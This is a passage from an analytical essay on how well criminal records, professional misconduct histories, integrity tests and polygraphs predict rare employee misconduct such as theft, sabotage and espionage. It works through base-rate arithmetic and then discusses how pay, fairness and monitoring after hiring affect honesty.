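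"Misconduct" here could mean a crime, frequent absence or swearing. BioMed Central's *Criminal background and job performance*, a blog post about the study, suggests that most of the cost to employers probably comes from absence and petty theft. Surveys indicate that employers mainly fear large court judgments for hiring someone who turns violent, but the post reports no systematic evidence for that fear.

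Staff with criminal records were also less likely to quit and stayed about 19 days longer than others, in jobs that lasted 169 days on average. Replacing a worker cost about $4,000, so Minor and colleagues valued the longer stay at about 2.5 percent of wages. For an employer filling routine jobs, that saving could offset some of the extra misconduct. The saving would matter much less in a job where one dishonest employee could empty the company's accounts.

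*The Relationship Between Criminal Records and Job Performance* (Griffith and Harris, 2020) studied 627 call center workers, about 40 percent of whom had a conviction, and found no significant link between convictions and performance. It measured things such as customer satisfaction and how often customers had to call back, so the result is little evidence about honesty. The sample was also limited to white women.

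### When the employer has seen the record

These results describe people whom employers chose to hire, often after seeing their records. Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants with records would break the rules if hired, compared with 10 of 100 other applicants. After careful interviews, the employer hires 40 of those with records, including only 5 who would break the rules. A researcher who studied the staff would find that 12.5 percent of employees with records broke the rules, compared with about 10 percent of the others. The researcher might conclude that a record hardly matters, even though the risk among applicants was three times as high for those with records.

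This problem is serious in the military study. Recruiters considered each applicant's age at the time of the offense, the seriousness of the offense, references and conduct in an interview. Senior officers had to approve waivers for felonies. The results show that an employer can find good workers among people with felony records if it selects them carefully, but they don't show what would happen if it ignored the records.

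The call centers seem to have been less selective. After allowing for location, job and work history, Minor and colleagues found that a criminal record lowered the chance of being hired by about 4 percentage points, from about 20 percent. The rejected applicants may still have been riskier than those hired. An employer that knows about a record might also watch that employee more closely or dismiss them more readily, which would make the record look more predictive than it is.

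Minor and colleagues also compared employers that collected criminal records with those that did not, and found no clear difference in misconduct. Among the employers that did collect them, those with a higher proportion of staff with records had less misconduct. Minor and colleagues suggest that these employers may be better at managing misconduct. Neither comparison shows what would happen if an employer stopped checking, because employers that choose not to check may differ from the rest in other ways.

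Employers did not have access to the teenage convictions, so selection by employers cannot easily explain the Dunedin result. The age of those convictions may explain more. Lundquist and colleagues cite research showing that the risk of reoffending falls steadily with time, until people with an old arrest are almost indistinguishable from the general population. An employer that treats a conviction from ten years ago like one from last year is ignoring much of the useful information in a criminal record.

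### Credit history

An employer might check an applicant's credit because debt could give an employee a motive to steal, and missed payments could be a sign of carelessness or poor self-control. But people also fall behind because they become ill, get divorced or lose a job, and a credit report may not distinguish them from people who spend recklessly. For example, an applicant may have poor credit because they have been out of work for a year, which is also why they are applying.

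Researchers have not settled whether poor credit predicts theft or other misconduct. The weak results for criminal convictions don't settle this, because debt can give an employee a motive that an old conviction doesn't. A convincing study would obtain applicants' credit histories before hiring, keep those histories from supervisors, and compare them with misconduct that someone else recorded later. It would also need to separate lasting habits from current money problems. If debt matters mainly as a motive, a check at hiring would miss employees who get into debt afterward.

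### Misconduct in the same occupation

A financial adviser who has cheated a client has shown a willingness to misuse the kind of access that the next job will provide. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) tested whether past misconduct predicts further misconduct, using the public records of everyone registered as an adviser in the United States between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. Some entries in these records don't indicate wrongdoing, so they counted only 6 of the 23 kinds of entry as misconduct, including regulatory offenses, crimes and disputes settled in the customer's favor.

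About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and between a quarter and a third of those had more than one offense. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The pattern also held when Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time, so differences between firms cannot fully explain it.

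The absolute risk in any one year is still low. Slides for the same research, *Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* by Egan, Matvos and Seru, show that a record raises the yearly chance of misconduct by 1.9 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on which other factors are taken into account. Combined with the fivefold risk, the higher figure implies that about 0.6 percent of all advisers commit recorded misconduct each year, compared with 2.8 percent of those with a record and 0.4 percent of those without. These are rough estimates, and the paper's averages for US counties are closer to 1 percent a year. If the 2.8 percent risk stayed constant, about a quarter of advisers with a record would offend again within ten years.

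The relative risk also depends on the comparison group. On these estimates, an adviser with a record is five times as likely to offend as the average adviser and seven times as likely as one with a clean record. The first ratio is lower because the average includes past offenders.

The next table compares these results with those for criminal records. Some of the rates are estimates, and they cover different lengths of time.

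| Group and earlier record | Outcome | With a record | Without | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military recruits, felony | Discharge for a legal offense | 6.6% | 5% | 1.3 |
| Sales staff, any criminal record | Dismissal for misconduct | 7.5% | 5.6% | 1.3 |
| Financial advisers, misconduct as an adviser | New misconduct within a year | 2.8% | 0.4% | 7 |

A record is far more informative for advisers, but in all three groups, people with a record have only about two more cases per 100 people than those without one. Even that small added risk could justify turning an adviser away if the cases are costly enough. Half of the settlements paid to advisers' customers were above $40,000, and the average was $550,000.

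Many firms hire such advisers anyway. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, and 44 percent of those find another job in the industry within a year. They tend to move to firms that employ more advisers with records, and these firms are less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct. Advisers were also more than twice as likely to commit misconduct if their firm's executives had records. An adviser's later offenses may therefore reflect the employer's tolerance as well as the adviser's character.

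Medicine provides evidence over a longer period. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 doctors whom state medical boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 matched doctors who had no disciplinary record and had graduated from the same three schools at about the same time. Researchers who didn't know which doctors had been disciplined searched their student files for criticism of their professional behavior.

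The disciplined doctors were about twice as likely as the others to have a record of unprofessional behavior as students (about 39 percent versus 20 percent, calculated from the published figures). The odds of having such a record are the number of doctors with one compared to the number without. They were about 39 to 61 for the disciplined doctors and 20 to 80 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.6. After adjusting for grades, test scores and other differences, Papadakis and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 3.0, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 4.8.

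*Disciplined Physicians Showed Warning Signs in Medical School* (2005), UCSF's summary of the study, says that disciplined doctors were three times more likely than their colleagues to have behaved unprofessionally as students. The correct figure for that comparison is two. The odds ratio of three is a reasonable estimate of how much more likely students with such a record were to face discipline later, because an odds ratio is close to a relative risk when the outcome is rare, as serious discipline is among doctors.

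The study cannot show the absolute risk of discipline, because the researchers chose to include one disciplined doctor for every two others. Suppose, for illustration, that boards eventually discipline 1 percent of graduates. The study's unadjusted proportions would then imply that about 1.9 percent of students with a record of unprofessional behavior would later face discipline, compared with 0.8 percent of the rest. A medical school that expelled every student with such a record would lose about 50 doctors who would never have faced discipline for each one who would have.

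Some kinds of behavior predicted later discipline better than others. Students whose files repeatedly described them as irresponsible, for example for missing clinics or failing to follow up on patients' care, had 8.5 times the odds of being disciplined. But few students fell into this group, so the plausible range is wide, from 1.8 to 40. Poor grades and low admission test scores were also linked to discipline, though less strongly than unprofessional behavior.

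The results held for doctors who graduated in the 1970s as well as for later graduates, so the warning signs were often decades old. Medical boards were also unlikely to be influenced by comments in old student files. The study is therefore good evidence that conduct in training reflects something lasting about a person, even though it does little to predict whether any one student will get into trouble.

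### Why a sample of offenders is not enough

Student files were informative about which doctors were later disciplined. About 61 percent of the disciplined doctors had no record of unprofessional behavior as students, compared with 80 percent of doctors without disciplinary records. Papadakis and colleagues could find this difference only because they examined both groups.

Surveys of employees caught committing fraud leave out honest employees. Suppose fraud examiners look into 100 cases and find that 90 of the fraudsters had no earlier conviction. We can't tell from this whether background checks help predict fraud unless we also know what share of honest employees have convictions.

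| Honest employees with a conviction | Fraudsters with a conviction | Odds of fraud for people with a conviction, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 5.4 times as high |
| 10% | 10% | The same |
| 20% | 10% | Less than half as high |

The 90 percent figure could hold whether people with convictions are much more likely, just as likely or even less likely than others to commit fraud. But rejecting everyone with a conviction would have screened out at most 10 of these 100 fraudsters, because the other 90 had none.

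Hiring policies also affect such figures. If a bank never hires anyone with a conviction, all its fraudsters will have clean records, however well convictions predict fraud. The figures also cover only fraud that was detected. People who have learned to avoid arrest may also be good at hiding fraud from an employer, so fraudsters who are never caught may have even fewer convictions.

### Are records better than questionnaires?

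Employers often assume that past conduct in a similar job predicts misconduct better than any questionnaire can, and a rough comparison supports this for financial advisers. Seven percent of advisers have a misconduct record, and they are five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Suppose an employer instead uses an overt integrity test to reject the worst-scoring 7 percent of applicants. Before correction, such tests correlate with detected theft at about .09. If the employer would catch 2.4 percent of all applicants stealing after hiring them, as in the group of 3,790 hires that OTA described, and scores follow a bell curve, the rejected applicants would be about 2.5 times as likely as average to be caught.

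Screening by past record could also prevent more misconduct than the test. Advisers with a record account for about 35 percent of new misconduct, while the rejected applicants in this example would account for about 18 percent of the detected thieves. But these figures come from different jobs and offenses, and a test designed for shop staff might do better or worse among financial advisers.

Studies that measured both personality and past behavior in the same people are less favorable to records, though they looked at crime and childhood behavior, not misconduct in an earlier job. In the Dunedin study, participants' own ratings of their self-control at 18 correlated at −.23 with misconduct at work eight years later, and aggression correlated at .24. Both predicted misconduct better than convictions or a diagnosis of conduct disorder did. This may be partly because participants reported both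 their personality and their misconduct, and had no job at stake when they answered the questionnaire. In the call centers, where applicants did have a job at stake, adding personality questions did not reduce the value of a criminal record for predicting dismissal for misconduct. That suggests the two carry different information, so an employer could gain from using both.

Unrecorded misconduct also complicates the comparison because, as with integrity tests, it can make a record look either less or more informative than it is. Some advisers with clean records have cheated customers who never noticed or complained, which makes the difference between advisers with and without records look smaller. But clumsy cheats may be caught repeatedly while skilled ones are never caught, and regulators may watch known offenders more closely. A record would then partly predict who gets caught, which is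 less useful to an employer than knowing who cheats.

Records are also available for only some applicants. A new graduate has no history in the job, and a network administrator who read colleagues' private files may have left without any record that the next employer could find. Advisers are unusual because a public register tracks them across firms, but about 65 percent of new misconduct among them still comes from advisers with previously clean records.

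## What a modest predictor achieves when serious misconduct is rare

The amount of misconduct a hiring test can prevent depends on how many applicants would otherwise commit it. Estimates of how many staff commit misconduct range from more than half, for theft among those who handle cash or goods, to about one in 100,000, for major espionage.

### How common misconduct is

The survey of shops, hospitals and factories that OTA reproduced comes from a 1983 report by John Clark and Richard Hollinger for the National Institute of Justice. They mailed questionnaires to random samples of staff at 47 companies and received 9,175 anonymous replies, a response rate of 54 percent. Among hospital workers, 27 percent said they had taken supplies in the past year, and 8 percent said they had taken or used medication meant for patients. Of the retail workers who had taken merchandise, about 70 percent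 had done so only one to three times in the year. The survey item closest to sabotage was damaging merchandise to buy it at a discount, which 1.3 percent of retail workers admitted.

Even an anonymous questionnaire asks people who have stolen to confess in writing. Wimbush and Dalton (1997), in *Base-Rate for Employee Theft*, used two methods that let workers answer without revealing whether they had stolen. In the unmatched-count technique, half the workers get a list of harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half get the same list plus a statement about theft. If the first group averages 1.8 true statements and the second 2.3, about half of the workers have stolen. In randomized response, a worker might privately toss a coin, answer "yes" on heads and answer truthfully on tails. If 75 percent say yes, 50 points come from workers who tossed heads and 25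 from the half who answered truthfully, so half of those who answered truthfully have stolen.

Both methods gave theft rates above 50 percent among staff with access to cash, supplies or goods, though the exact rate depended on how much theft counted as trivial. Protecting respondents' privacy makes the estimates less precise. With 200 workers in each group and a typical spread in their counts, the unmatched-count estimate in the example could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low.

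Employers' own records give far lower figures. Security Magazine reports that surveyed retailers with more than 1.4 million employees caught one in 35 of them stealing in 2017. *Internal Theft Sours Retail Relationships* (ASIS International, 2023) reports that retailers in the same survey caught 44,834 employees in 2022. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2018 that US government agencies formally discipline about 17,000 people a year for misconduct of any kind.

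Only a rough bound exists for the rate of espionage. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. The Council judged that major threats would still be very rare even if there were ten times as many as the press had reported.

| Conduct | Group | How it came to light | Share |
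|---|---|---|---|
| Theft above a trivial level | Staff with access to cash or goods | Indirect questions | Over 50% |
| Any theft in the past year | Retail staff | Anonymous survey | 35% |
| Taking merchandise in the past year | Retail staff | Anonymous survey | 6.6% |
| Theft in one year | Retail staff | The employer caught them | 2.9% |
| Any misconduct in one year | US federal civilian staff | Formal discipline | Under 1% |
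| Major espionage over a career | FBI agents | The government caught them | About 0.001% |

Much of the range comes from definitions, since the older retail survey's 35 percent includes misuse of a staff discount. The figures also depend on the period each survey covers. Hollinger (2014) describes a later survey in which 35 percent of employees admitted ever stealing from an employer. The match with the retail figure is a coincidence, because the older survey asked about a single year.

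Official figures also depend on what an employer does after it learns of misconduct. A US agency can offer an employee a "last chance agreement" instead of a suspension, which keeps the case out of the count of formal discipline. Government Executive's *Some DHS agencies are more likely to discipline employees than supervisors* (2024) reports that in the parts of the Department of Homeland Security that GAO examined, most allegations led to informal action or none. Some of those allegations were presumably false, so not all of the gap between allegations and discipline is unpunished misconduct.

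The estimate is also uncertain because some people didn't answer the survey. If the 54 percent response rate applied to shops, the true share of retail thieves could be anywhere from 19 percent, if none of the people who didn't answer had stolen, to 65 percent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but an employer shouldn't treat the 35 percent figure as accurate to the nearest percentage point. It should also use the estimate for the kind of misconduct it is worried about. The base rate is perhaps 30 percent for pilfering from a shop, but well below 1 percent for emptying an account at a bank.

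### Screening 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a company, and 100 of them (1 percent) would commit a serious offense if hired. The company gives everyone an integrity test and rejects the 2,000 with the worst scores.

The calculation requires several assumptions. Every applicant has some propensity to offend, these propensities follow a bell curve, and the offenders are the 100 people with the highest propensity. Test scores also follow a bell curve and are related to propensity equally strongly at every level. The correlation between scores and propensity is either .13, the 1992 review's corrected figure for overt tests and theft, or .32, the 2012 review's corrected average for misconduct of all kinds.

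The 100 offenders are all at least 2.33 standard deviations above the average propensity, and their own average is 2.67. With a correlation of .13, their test scores are on average only .13 × 2.67 = .35 standard deviations worse than everyone else's. But the company rejects only people who score at least .84 standard deviations worse than average, so most offenders pass. The exact share it rejects is

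$$P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{offender}) = \frac{1}{0.01}\int_{2.33}^{\infty} \Phi\left(\frac{ry - 0.84}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)\varphi(y)\,dy$$

where $r$ is the correlation, $y$ is a person's propensity, $\varphi(y)$ is the height of the bell curve at that point and $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value.

With a correlation of .13, the company rejects 31 of the 100 offenders and hires the other 69, who make up 0.86 percent of its 8,000 new staff. Rejecting 2,000 people at random would have removed 20 offenders, so the test removes 11 more than chance. Of the 2,000 people rejected, 1,969 would never have offended.

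With a correlation of .32, the offenders' average score is .85 standard deviations worse than normal. That is almost exactly at the cutoff, so the company rejects about half of them. The next table gives both results and the results for a common form of misconduct that 30 percent of applicants would commit.

| Base rate | Correlation | Rate among those hired | Share of offenders rejected | Share of those rejected who would not have offended |
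|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 (useless test) | 1.00% | 20% | 99.0% |
| 1% | .13 | 0.86% | 31% | 98.5% |
| 1% | .32 | 0.62% | 50% | 97.5% |
| 30% | 0 (useless test) | 30.0% | 20% | 70.0% |
| 30% | .13 | 28.4% | 24% | 63.5% |
| 30% | .32 | 25.8% | 31% | 53.2% |

When misconduct is common, the applicants a test rejects are much more likely to be people who would have offended, mainly because so many applicants would. The test also keeps out more offenders. With a correlation of .13, it spares the company about 163 offenders per 10,000 hires at the higher base rate and 14 at the lower one.

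However, the test reduces the rare offense by a larger proportion, 14 percent compared with 5 percent for the common one. This result assumes that rare offenders simply have an extreme amount of the same propensity that leads to the common offense. If a serious offense has its own causes, such as a sudden debt or an approach from a foreign government, the correlation for that offense may be lower and the advantage may vanish.

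The result also depends on what the correlation measures. The table treats .13 as the correlation between scores and an underlying propensity. If .13 were instead the correlation between scores and a yes-or-no record of an offense that 1 percent of people commit, the offense's rarity would have lowered it, and the underlying correlation would be about .49. The company would then reject 69 of the 100 offenders, and the rate among its hires would fall to 0.38 percent. Ones and colleagues adjusted some of their coefficients for this problem, but it is unclear whether they adjusted the coefficients behind the .13.

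Counts from real studies give some idea of which version is realistic. OTA printed the results of five studies that compared test scores with later theft or something close to it. In the largest, the study of 3,790 hires, 2,220 had failed the test and 1,570 had passed. The employers caught 75 of those who had failed (3.4 percent) and 16 of those who had passed (1.0 percent). Fitting the bell-curve model to these counts gives an underlying correlation of about .29. In another study, of 801 people, the employer caught 3.3 percent of those who had failed and 2.1 percent of those who had passed, which gives an underlying correlation of about .12.

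So .13 and .32 seem to cover a realistic range, at least for thieves whom employers catch. Neither estimate is precise. The study of 801 people included only 21 known thieves, and test publishers conducted all five studies.

Across the five studies, between 73 and 97 percent of the people who failed the test were not caught stealing. Critics treat these people as honest applicants whom a test would have kept out of work. Publishers reply, according to OTA, that an unknown number of them stole without being caught. The publishers are probably right about petty theft, since about a third of workers admit to some. Their reply is weaker for theft serious enough to justify rejecting an applicant, because the rarer the offense, the closer the share of rejections that are mistaken comes to 100 percent.

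### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph is the best-known test used to screen for something very rare. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Several US agencies use it on staff with access to secrets.

The National Research Council illustrated the difficulty by imagining polygraph tests of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of .90, which it thought was higher than a real polygraph could achieve. An index of .90 means that, given one liar and one truthful person, the liar would look more deceptive 90 percent of the time. Guessing would score .50, and the integrity tests in the example above would score about .60 and .73. An examiner can set the polygraph test to catch most spies or to spare most loyal employees.

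| Result | Spies, if set to catch most | Loyal employees | Spies, if set to limit false alarms | Loyal employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the more suspicious setting, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. A spy is still five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee, since 80 percent of spies fail and 16 percent of loyal employees do. But the odds that any given employee is a spy start at 10 to 9,990, and failing the test multiplies those odds by five, to only about 1 to 200. If police give the same test to a group of suspects, half of them guilty, the odds start even and failing raises them to 5 to 1, so 83 percent of those who fail are guilty.

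For this reason the base rate matters more than the quality of the test. Murphy had already argued in *Detecting Infrequent Deception* (1987) that screening for rare lies would require far more accuracy than even the polygraph's strongest supporters claimed it had. Suppose an agency wants at least half of the people who fail the test to be spies. If the test catches eight of the ten spies, it can fail no more than eight of the 9,990 loyal employees. The assumed rate of one spy in 1,000 is probably too high. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the suspicious setting would fail about 2,000 loyal people for every spy it caught.

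The research behind the polygraph also had little to do with screening. The Council based its estimates of accuracy on 57 studies of questions about specific incidents, usually a mock crime. Someone who took part in a mock theft knows exactly what the lie is, but an employee asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may not know whether a conversation at home counts. The Council found only one field study on the accuracy of screening job applicants, and it was flawed. A spy with time and a government's help might also learn to control the responses that the machine records. Overall, the Council called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak".

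The Council still thought polygraph programs could be useful in another way, because people who believe the test works may confess, or may decide not to apply or not to spy. But managers may believe in it too and relax other precautions. The Council advised agencies that kept the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The Department of Energy later cut the number of employees subject to polygraph screening from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the suspicious setting, that would reduce the number of loyal people who fail from about 3,200 to 400 or fewer. If the remaining jobs are also those that spies most want, the base rate among the people tested would rise, and a person who failed would be more likely to be a spy.

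Researchers have disagreed about the polygraph ever since. In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed 15 years of newer studies of the most common polygraph test and concluded that the quality of research had barely improved and that the Council's conclusions still stood. Honts, Thurber and Handler were much more positive in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (2021), which combined 138 datasets. They found a correlation of .69 between whether people were lying and how the test classified them, and no sign that researchers had left unfavorable results unpublished. Handler works for Converus, which sells lie-detection technology.

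The dispute makes little difference to screening. *Polygraph accuracy*, a page on a British polygraph website, converts the result from Honts and colleagues into an accuracy index of about .91, almost exactly what the Council assumed when it calculated 1,598 false alarms. The page also gives the American Polygraph Association's figure of about 85 percent for screening tests. If 85 percent of spies failed and 85 percent of loyal employees passed, an agency with ten spies among 10,000 staff would catch eight or nine spies and wrongly suspect about 1,500 loyal employees.

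### When a weak test pays for itself

Employers who use integrity tests have a good answer to much of this, which is that they are trying to hire a better workforce and do not need to be right about each applicant. *Integrity Testing Debate Continues*, a defense of the tests against OTA's report, points out that OTA knew of no better alternative and accuses it of underestimating what theft costs employers. A high share of mistaken rejections also does not settle whether to use such a test. As *Misconceptions in Martin and Terris's (1991) "Predicting Infrequent Behavior"* (1993) argued, that decision depends on the harms and benefits of each possible outcome.

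Those costs can go straight into the example. A company that rejects a fifth of its applicants has to test 1.25 people for every job, and find an extra quarter of an applicant. The test saves money if

$$(b - h)L > 1.25c + 0.25a$$

where $b$ is the base rate, $h$ is the rate among those hired, $L$ is the average loss from one offender, $c$ is the cost of testing one applicant, and $a$ is the cost of finding one more applicant who is just as good. The table gives the smallest loss per offender at which a $10 test would pay for itself. In one column, applicants are plentiful and another costs $20 to find. In the other they are scarce, as skilled engineers might be, and another costs $5,000.

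| Base rate | Correlation | Offenders avoided per 10,000 hires | Break-even loss, plentiful applicants | Break-even loss, scarce applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | .13 | 14 | $12,900 | $930,000 |
| 1% | .32 | 38 | $4,600 | $330,000 |
| 30% | .13 | 163 | $1,100 | $78,000 |
| 30% | .32 | 420 | $420 | $30,000 |

In a 2017 survey reported by Security Magazine, retailers recovered about $940 for each dishonest employee they caught. They probably lost more than that, since thieves rarely still have everything they took. If theft on that scale is common, an integrity test could pay for itself in a shop with many applicants. It is much less likely to do so if the 30 percent includes everyone who has misused a staff discount, because most of them cost the shop very little.

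The reduction is also hard to detect. A company that hires 5,000 people with the weaker test should expect 43 serious offenders instead of 50, but chance alone typically moves that number by about seven from one group of hires to the next. Even a large employer could use the test for years without learning from its own records whether it works, and would have to rely on research from other companies.

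Suppose a company instead hires ten network administrators, each with a 1 percent chance of committing a serious offense. The chance that at least one of them will is 9.6 percent. Screening with the weaker test reduces this to 8.3 percent, and screening with the stronger one reduces it to 6.0 percent. If such an offense would cost $10 million, even the weaker test is worth about $13,600 per hire, and the company should clearly use it unless suitable candidates are extremely scarce. But most of the risk remains with either test, and the company won't hire enough administrators for the average savings to make up for one ruinous loss. The argument from thousands of hires shows that a weak test can be worth buying, but not that the people who pass it can safely be trusted with everything.

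The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone other than the employer. In the first example, 1,969 people lost a job over something they would never have done. If other companies use similar tests, many of the same people will fail again, and none of those companies will bear the harm. OTA reported that between 30 and 60 percent of people fall below the passing score on such tests, so the number affected could be large. It also thought that being labeled likely dishonest carries more stigma than doing poorly on most other tests.

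### Sabotage and other rare acts

Most of the evidence on hiring tests concerns theft, absence and general rule-breaking. Researchers know much less about who commits sabotage, mainly because there are so few cases to study. Suppose one in 1,000 employees would sabotage the company's systems, and a researcher persuades employers to hire 10,000 people regardless of their test scores. The study would be far larger than any of the five OTA examined, and it would include about ten saboteurs. If a fifth of all applicants fail the test, a useless test would fail two of the ten on average. In the bell-curve model, a test with a correlation of .13 would fail three or four. But a useless test would by chance fail three or more about a third of the time, so the result would not show whether the test was useful. Anyone testing AI models for rare failures has the same problem.

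Sabotage is also harder to recognize. A shop can count its stock and find that something is missing, even if it doesn't know who took it. A database may be deleted out of malice or by mistake, and unless someone investigates, the company is likely to record it as a mistake. A broad questionnaire on misconduct doesn't supply the missing data on sabotage, because the scores mostly reflect lateness, long breaks and other acts that many people admit to. Even the polygraph test that the Department of Energy used to screen for espionage and sabotage had been validated only in a simulation, according to the National Research Council.

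Results for theft also may not carry over to sabotage. Sackett distinguishes misconduct that people start for their own reasons, such as greed or excitement, from misconduct that responds to something at work, such as revenge for unfair treatment. Sabotage is probably a response to something at work more often than theft is. Personality still matters, because people differ in how readily they see injustice and in whether they retaliate or complain. But the provocation may be a demotion three years after the hiring test, which no one could have predicted from the applicant's answers.

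Better evidence would do little to improve judgments about one person. In the example with a 1 percent base rate and a correlation of .13, an applicant who fails the test has a 1.5 percent chance of offending, and one who passes has a 0.86 percent chance. An employer can be confident that either will probably behave, but it could have been confident of that before the test. For the common offense, the chances are 37 percent for an applicant who fails and 28 percent for one who passes, which are too close to justify calling anyone a thief or vouching for anyone. The polygraph in the Council's example separates people much better. Passing it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200, but two of the ten spies still pass.

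## What keeps employees honest after they are hired

The hiring methods examined so far leave most of the risk in place, yet employers still give staff cash, keys and passwords. Employers may rely less on accurate predictions than on pay, reputation, supervision, the law, and dividing tasks so that nobody can do much harm alone.

Martin and Mercer support this view, writing that most known human insiders became harmful after they joined. Their claim is probably true of the known cases, but it is weaker evidence against screening than it seems.

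### When insiders turn

Martin and Mercer draw on case histories in a 2024 book by Martin. The most specific British figure comes from a 2013 study by CPNI (now NPSA), the agency Martin once headed. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* describes the study as a review of insider cases from the UK and overseas. Only 6 percent of the incidents were deliberate infiltration, in which someone joins in order to do harm, according to *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a British police science magazine. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015), a short guide for employers, uses the same study to warn that staff who join without malicious intent may change loyalties later.

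American research on spies suggests the same. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) examined 150 people who had spied or tried to. It concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to spy, and that most decide later because of opportunity, need or a change in their lives. A quarter had been through a crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they spied or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the research to 209 people. Of the 67 who began after 1990, 60 percent volunteered, 40 percent were recruited, and 28 percent had money as a motive, down from more than 40 percent in earlier decades.

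PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service, CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005) reports on a study by the US Secret Service and a computer security team at Carnegie Mellon University of 49 incidents in which insiders sabotaged computer systems. Most of the attackers were disgruntled former employees, and most had acted after something went wrong for them at work. Some employers never switch off a departing worker's access, and others miss one of the ways that worker can get in. The threat of dismissal cannot deter someone the company has already dismissed, so a network administrator may be most dangerous just after leaving.

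All these studies cover only known insiders, which limits what they can show. Herbig and Wiskoff used only public sources, and they note that classified government records contain more cases. The number of public cases also depends on policy. It tripled in the 1980s partly because the government had become more willing to prosecute spies openly. A quarter of the 150 spies in their sample were caught before they could pass on any information, so the sample includes many clumsy beginners and probably too few trained infiltrators.

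The studies also lack a comparison group of loyal employees, many of whom will have been through a divorce or a death too. Herbig and Wiskoff acknowledge this problem for the warning signs, such as debt, that the government considers when granting clearances. About 80 percent of the spies had shown at least one, but so many loyal employees do too that the signs alone cannot predict espionage.

A low share of infiltrators among malicious insiders may even mean that screening works. Suppose that 100 people apply to an agency in order to harm it, and vetting keeps out 90 of them. Another 150 employees join honestly but turn against the agency. Infiltrators then make up 10 of the 160 malicious insiders, or about 6 percent. Without vetting, they would have made up 100 of 250, or 40 percent. Someone who saw only the 6 percent might wrongly conclude that vetting was a waste of money.

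Better vetting might have kept out some recent spies. The Washington Times (2008) reported that nine of the 11 most recent American spies had held clearances, and that three of those nine had hidden parts of their past or used false identities or documents when they applied. Those lies don't prove that the three already planned to spy, and Herbig warned that 11 cases were too few to establish a trend.

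Misconduct can be predictable at hiring even when an employee turns against the employer only later. Integrity and personality tests measure dispositions, which people can have before they plan any harm. In the Dunedin study, misconduct at work was related to self-control measured eight years earlier, at age 18, long before most participants could have had a grievance against that employer. Someone can join with honest intentions and still be more likely than their colleagues to take revenge for a demotion. Employers therefore have good reason both to vet applicants and to keep taking precautions after hiring them.

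### Unfair treatment compared with personality

QIC-WD's summary of meta-analyses reports more misconduct where working conditions are bad, which is what we would expect if those conditions make people misbehave. Workers who consider their employer fair and supportive commit less misconduct, as do those with ethical managers. Workers who experience job insecurity, burnout, exclusion by colleagues or abusive supervision commit more. People mistreated by colleagues tend to respond with misconduct that is at least as severe, so one person's behavior can spread through a group.

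Length of service, however, is unrelated to misconduct. If jobs steadily corrupted people, long-serving staff would behave worse, unless employers had already dismissed the worst of them. Herbig and Wiskoff did find that the most damaging spies tended to be older people who had held positions of trust for years, but long service may increase the harm people can do without making them more likely to do it.

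*Investigation of the relationship between organizational cynicism and counterproductive work behaviors* (Çivilidağ, Durmaz and Uslu, 2025) reports a correlation of .45 between organizational cynicism and misconduct across 22 studies of 7,331 people. Organizational cynicism, one reaction to bad treatment, is the belief that one's employer is dishonest, along with the resentment and disparaging behavior that accompany it. The comparable uncorrected correlations for the personality traits that best predict misconduct are .29 for conscientiousness and .28 for agreeableness, ignoring the signs. Like the cynicism figure, these rely heavily on workers' own reports.

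Part of cynicism's lead may come from the questionnaires. If readiness to admit faults inflated a true correlation of .15 for conscientiousness to .29, it would also inflate one of .34 for cynicism to .45. Cynicism would still be ahead, but its definition includes disparaging the employer, which is already close to misconduct. Cynicism also may not cause the misconduct. A thief may decide afterward that the company deserved it, and a hostile person may resent any employer.

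The comparison therefore doesn't show that situations matter more than character. Both contribute to cynicism, since two people with the same manager can come to different conclusions about the company. To separate the effects of situation and character, a study has to change the situation without changing the people.

### When employers change pay or monitoring

*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) studied a manufacturer that temporarily cut pay by 15 percent at two plants and left it unchanged at a third. Theft rose at both plants with pay cuts, but it rose less at the one where managers explained the cut thoroughly and showed regret. Theft fell again when normal pay returned. The company had not replaced its workforce, so hiring cannot explain the change. But each explanation was given at only one plant, so local causes could account for some of the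 difference in theft between the two.

Better monitoring can reduce theft in the same way. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) followed 392 restaurants that installed software to detect likely theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the study could compare those that had it with those that did not yet have it. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because workers changed their behavior, not because the restaurants replaced them. This is the most direct support for the idea that supervision keeps many employees honest even when a hiring test has not selected them well.

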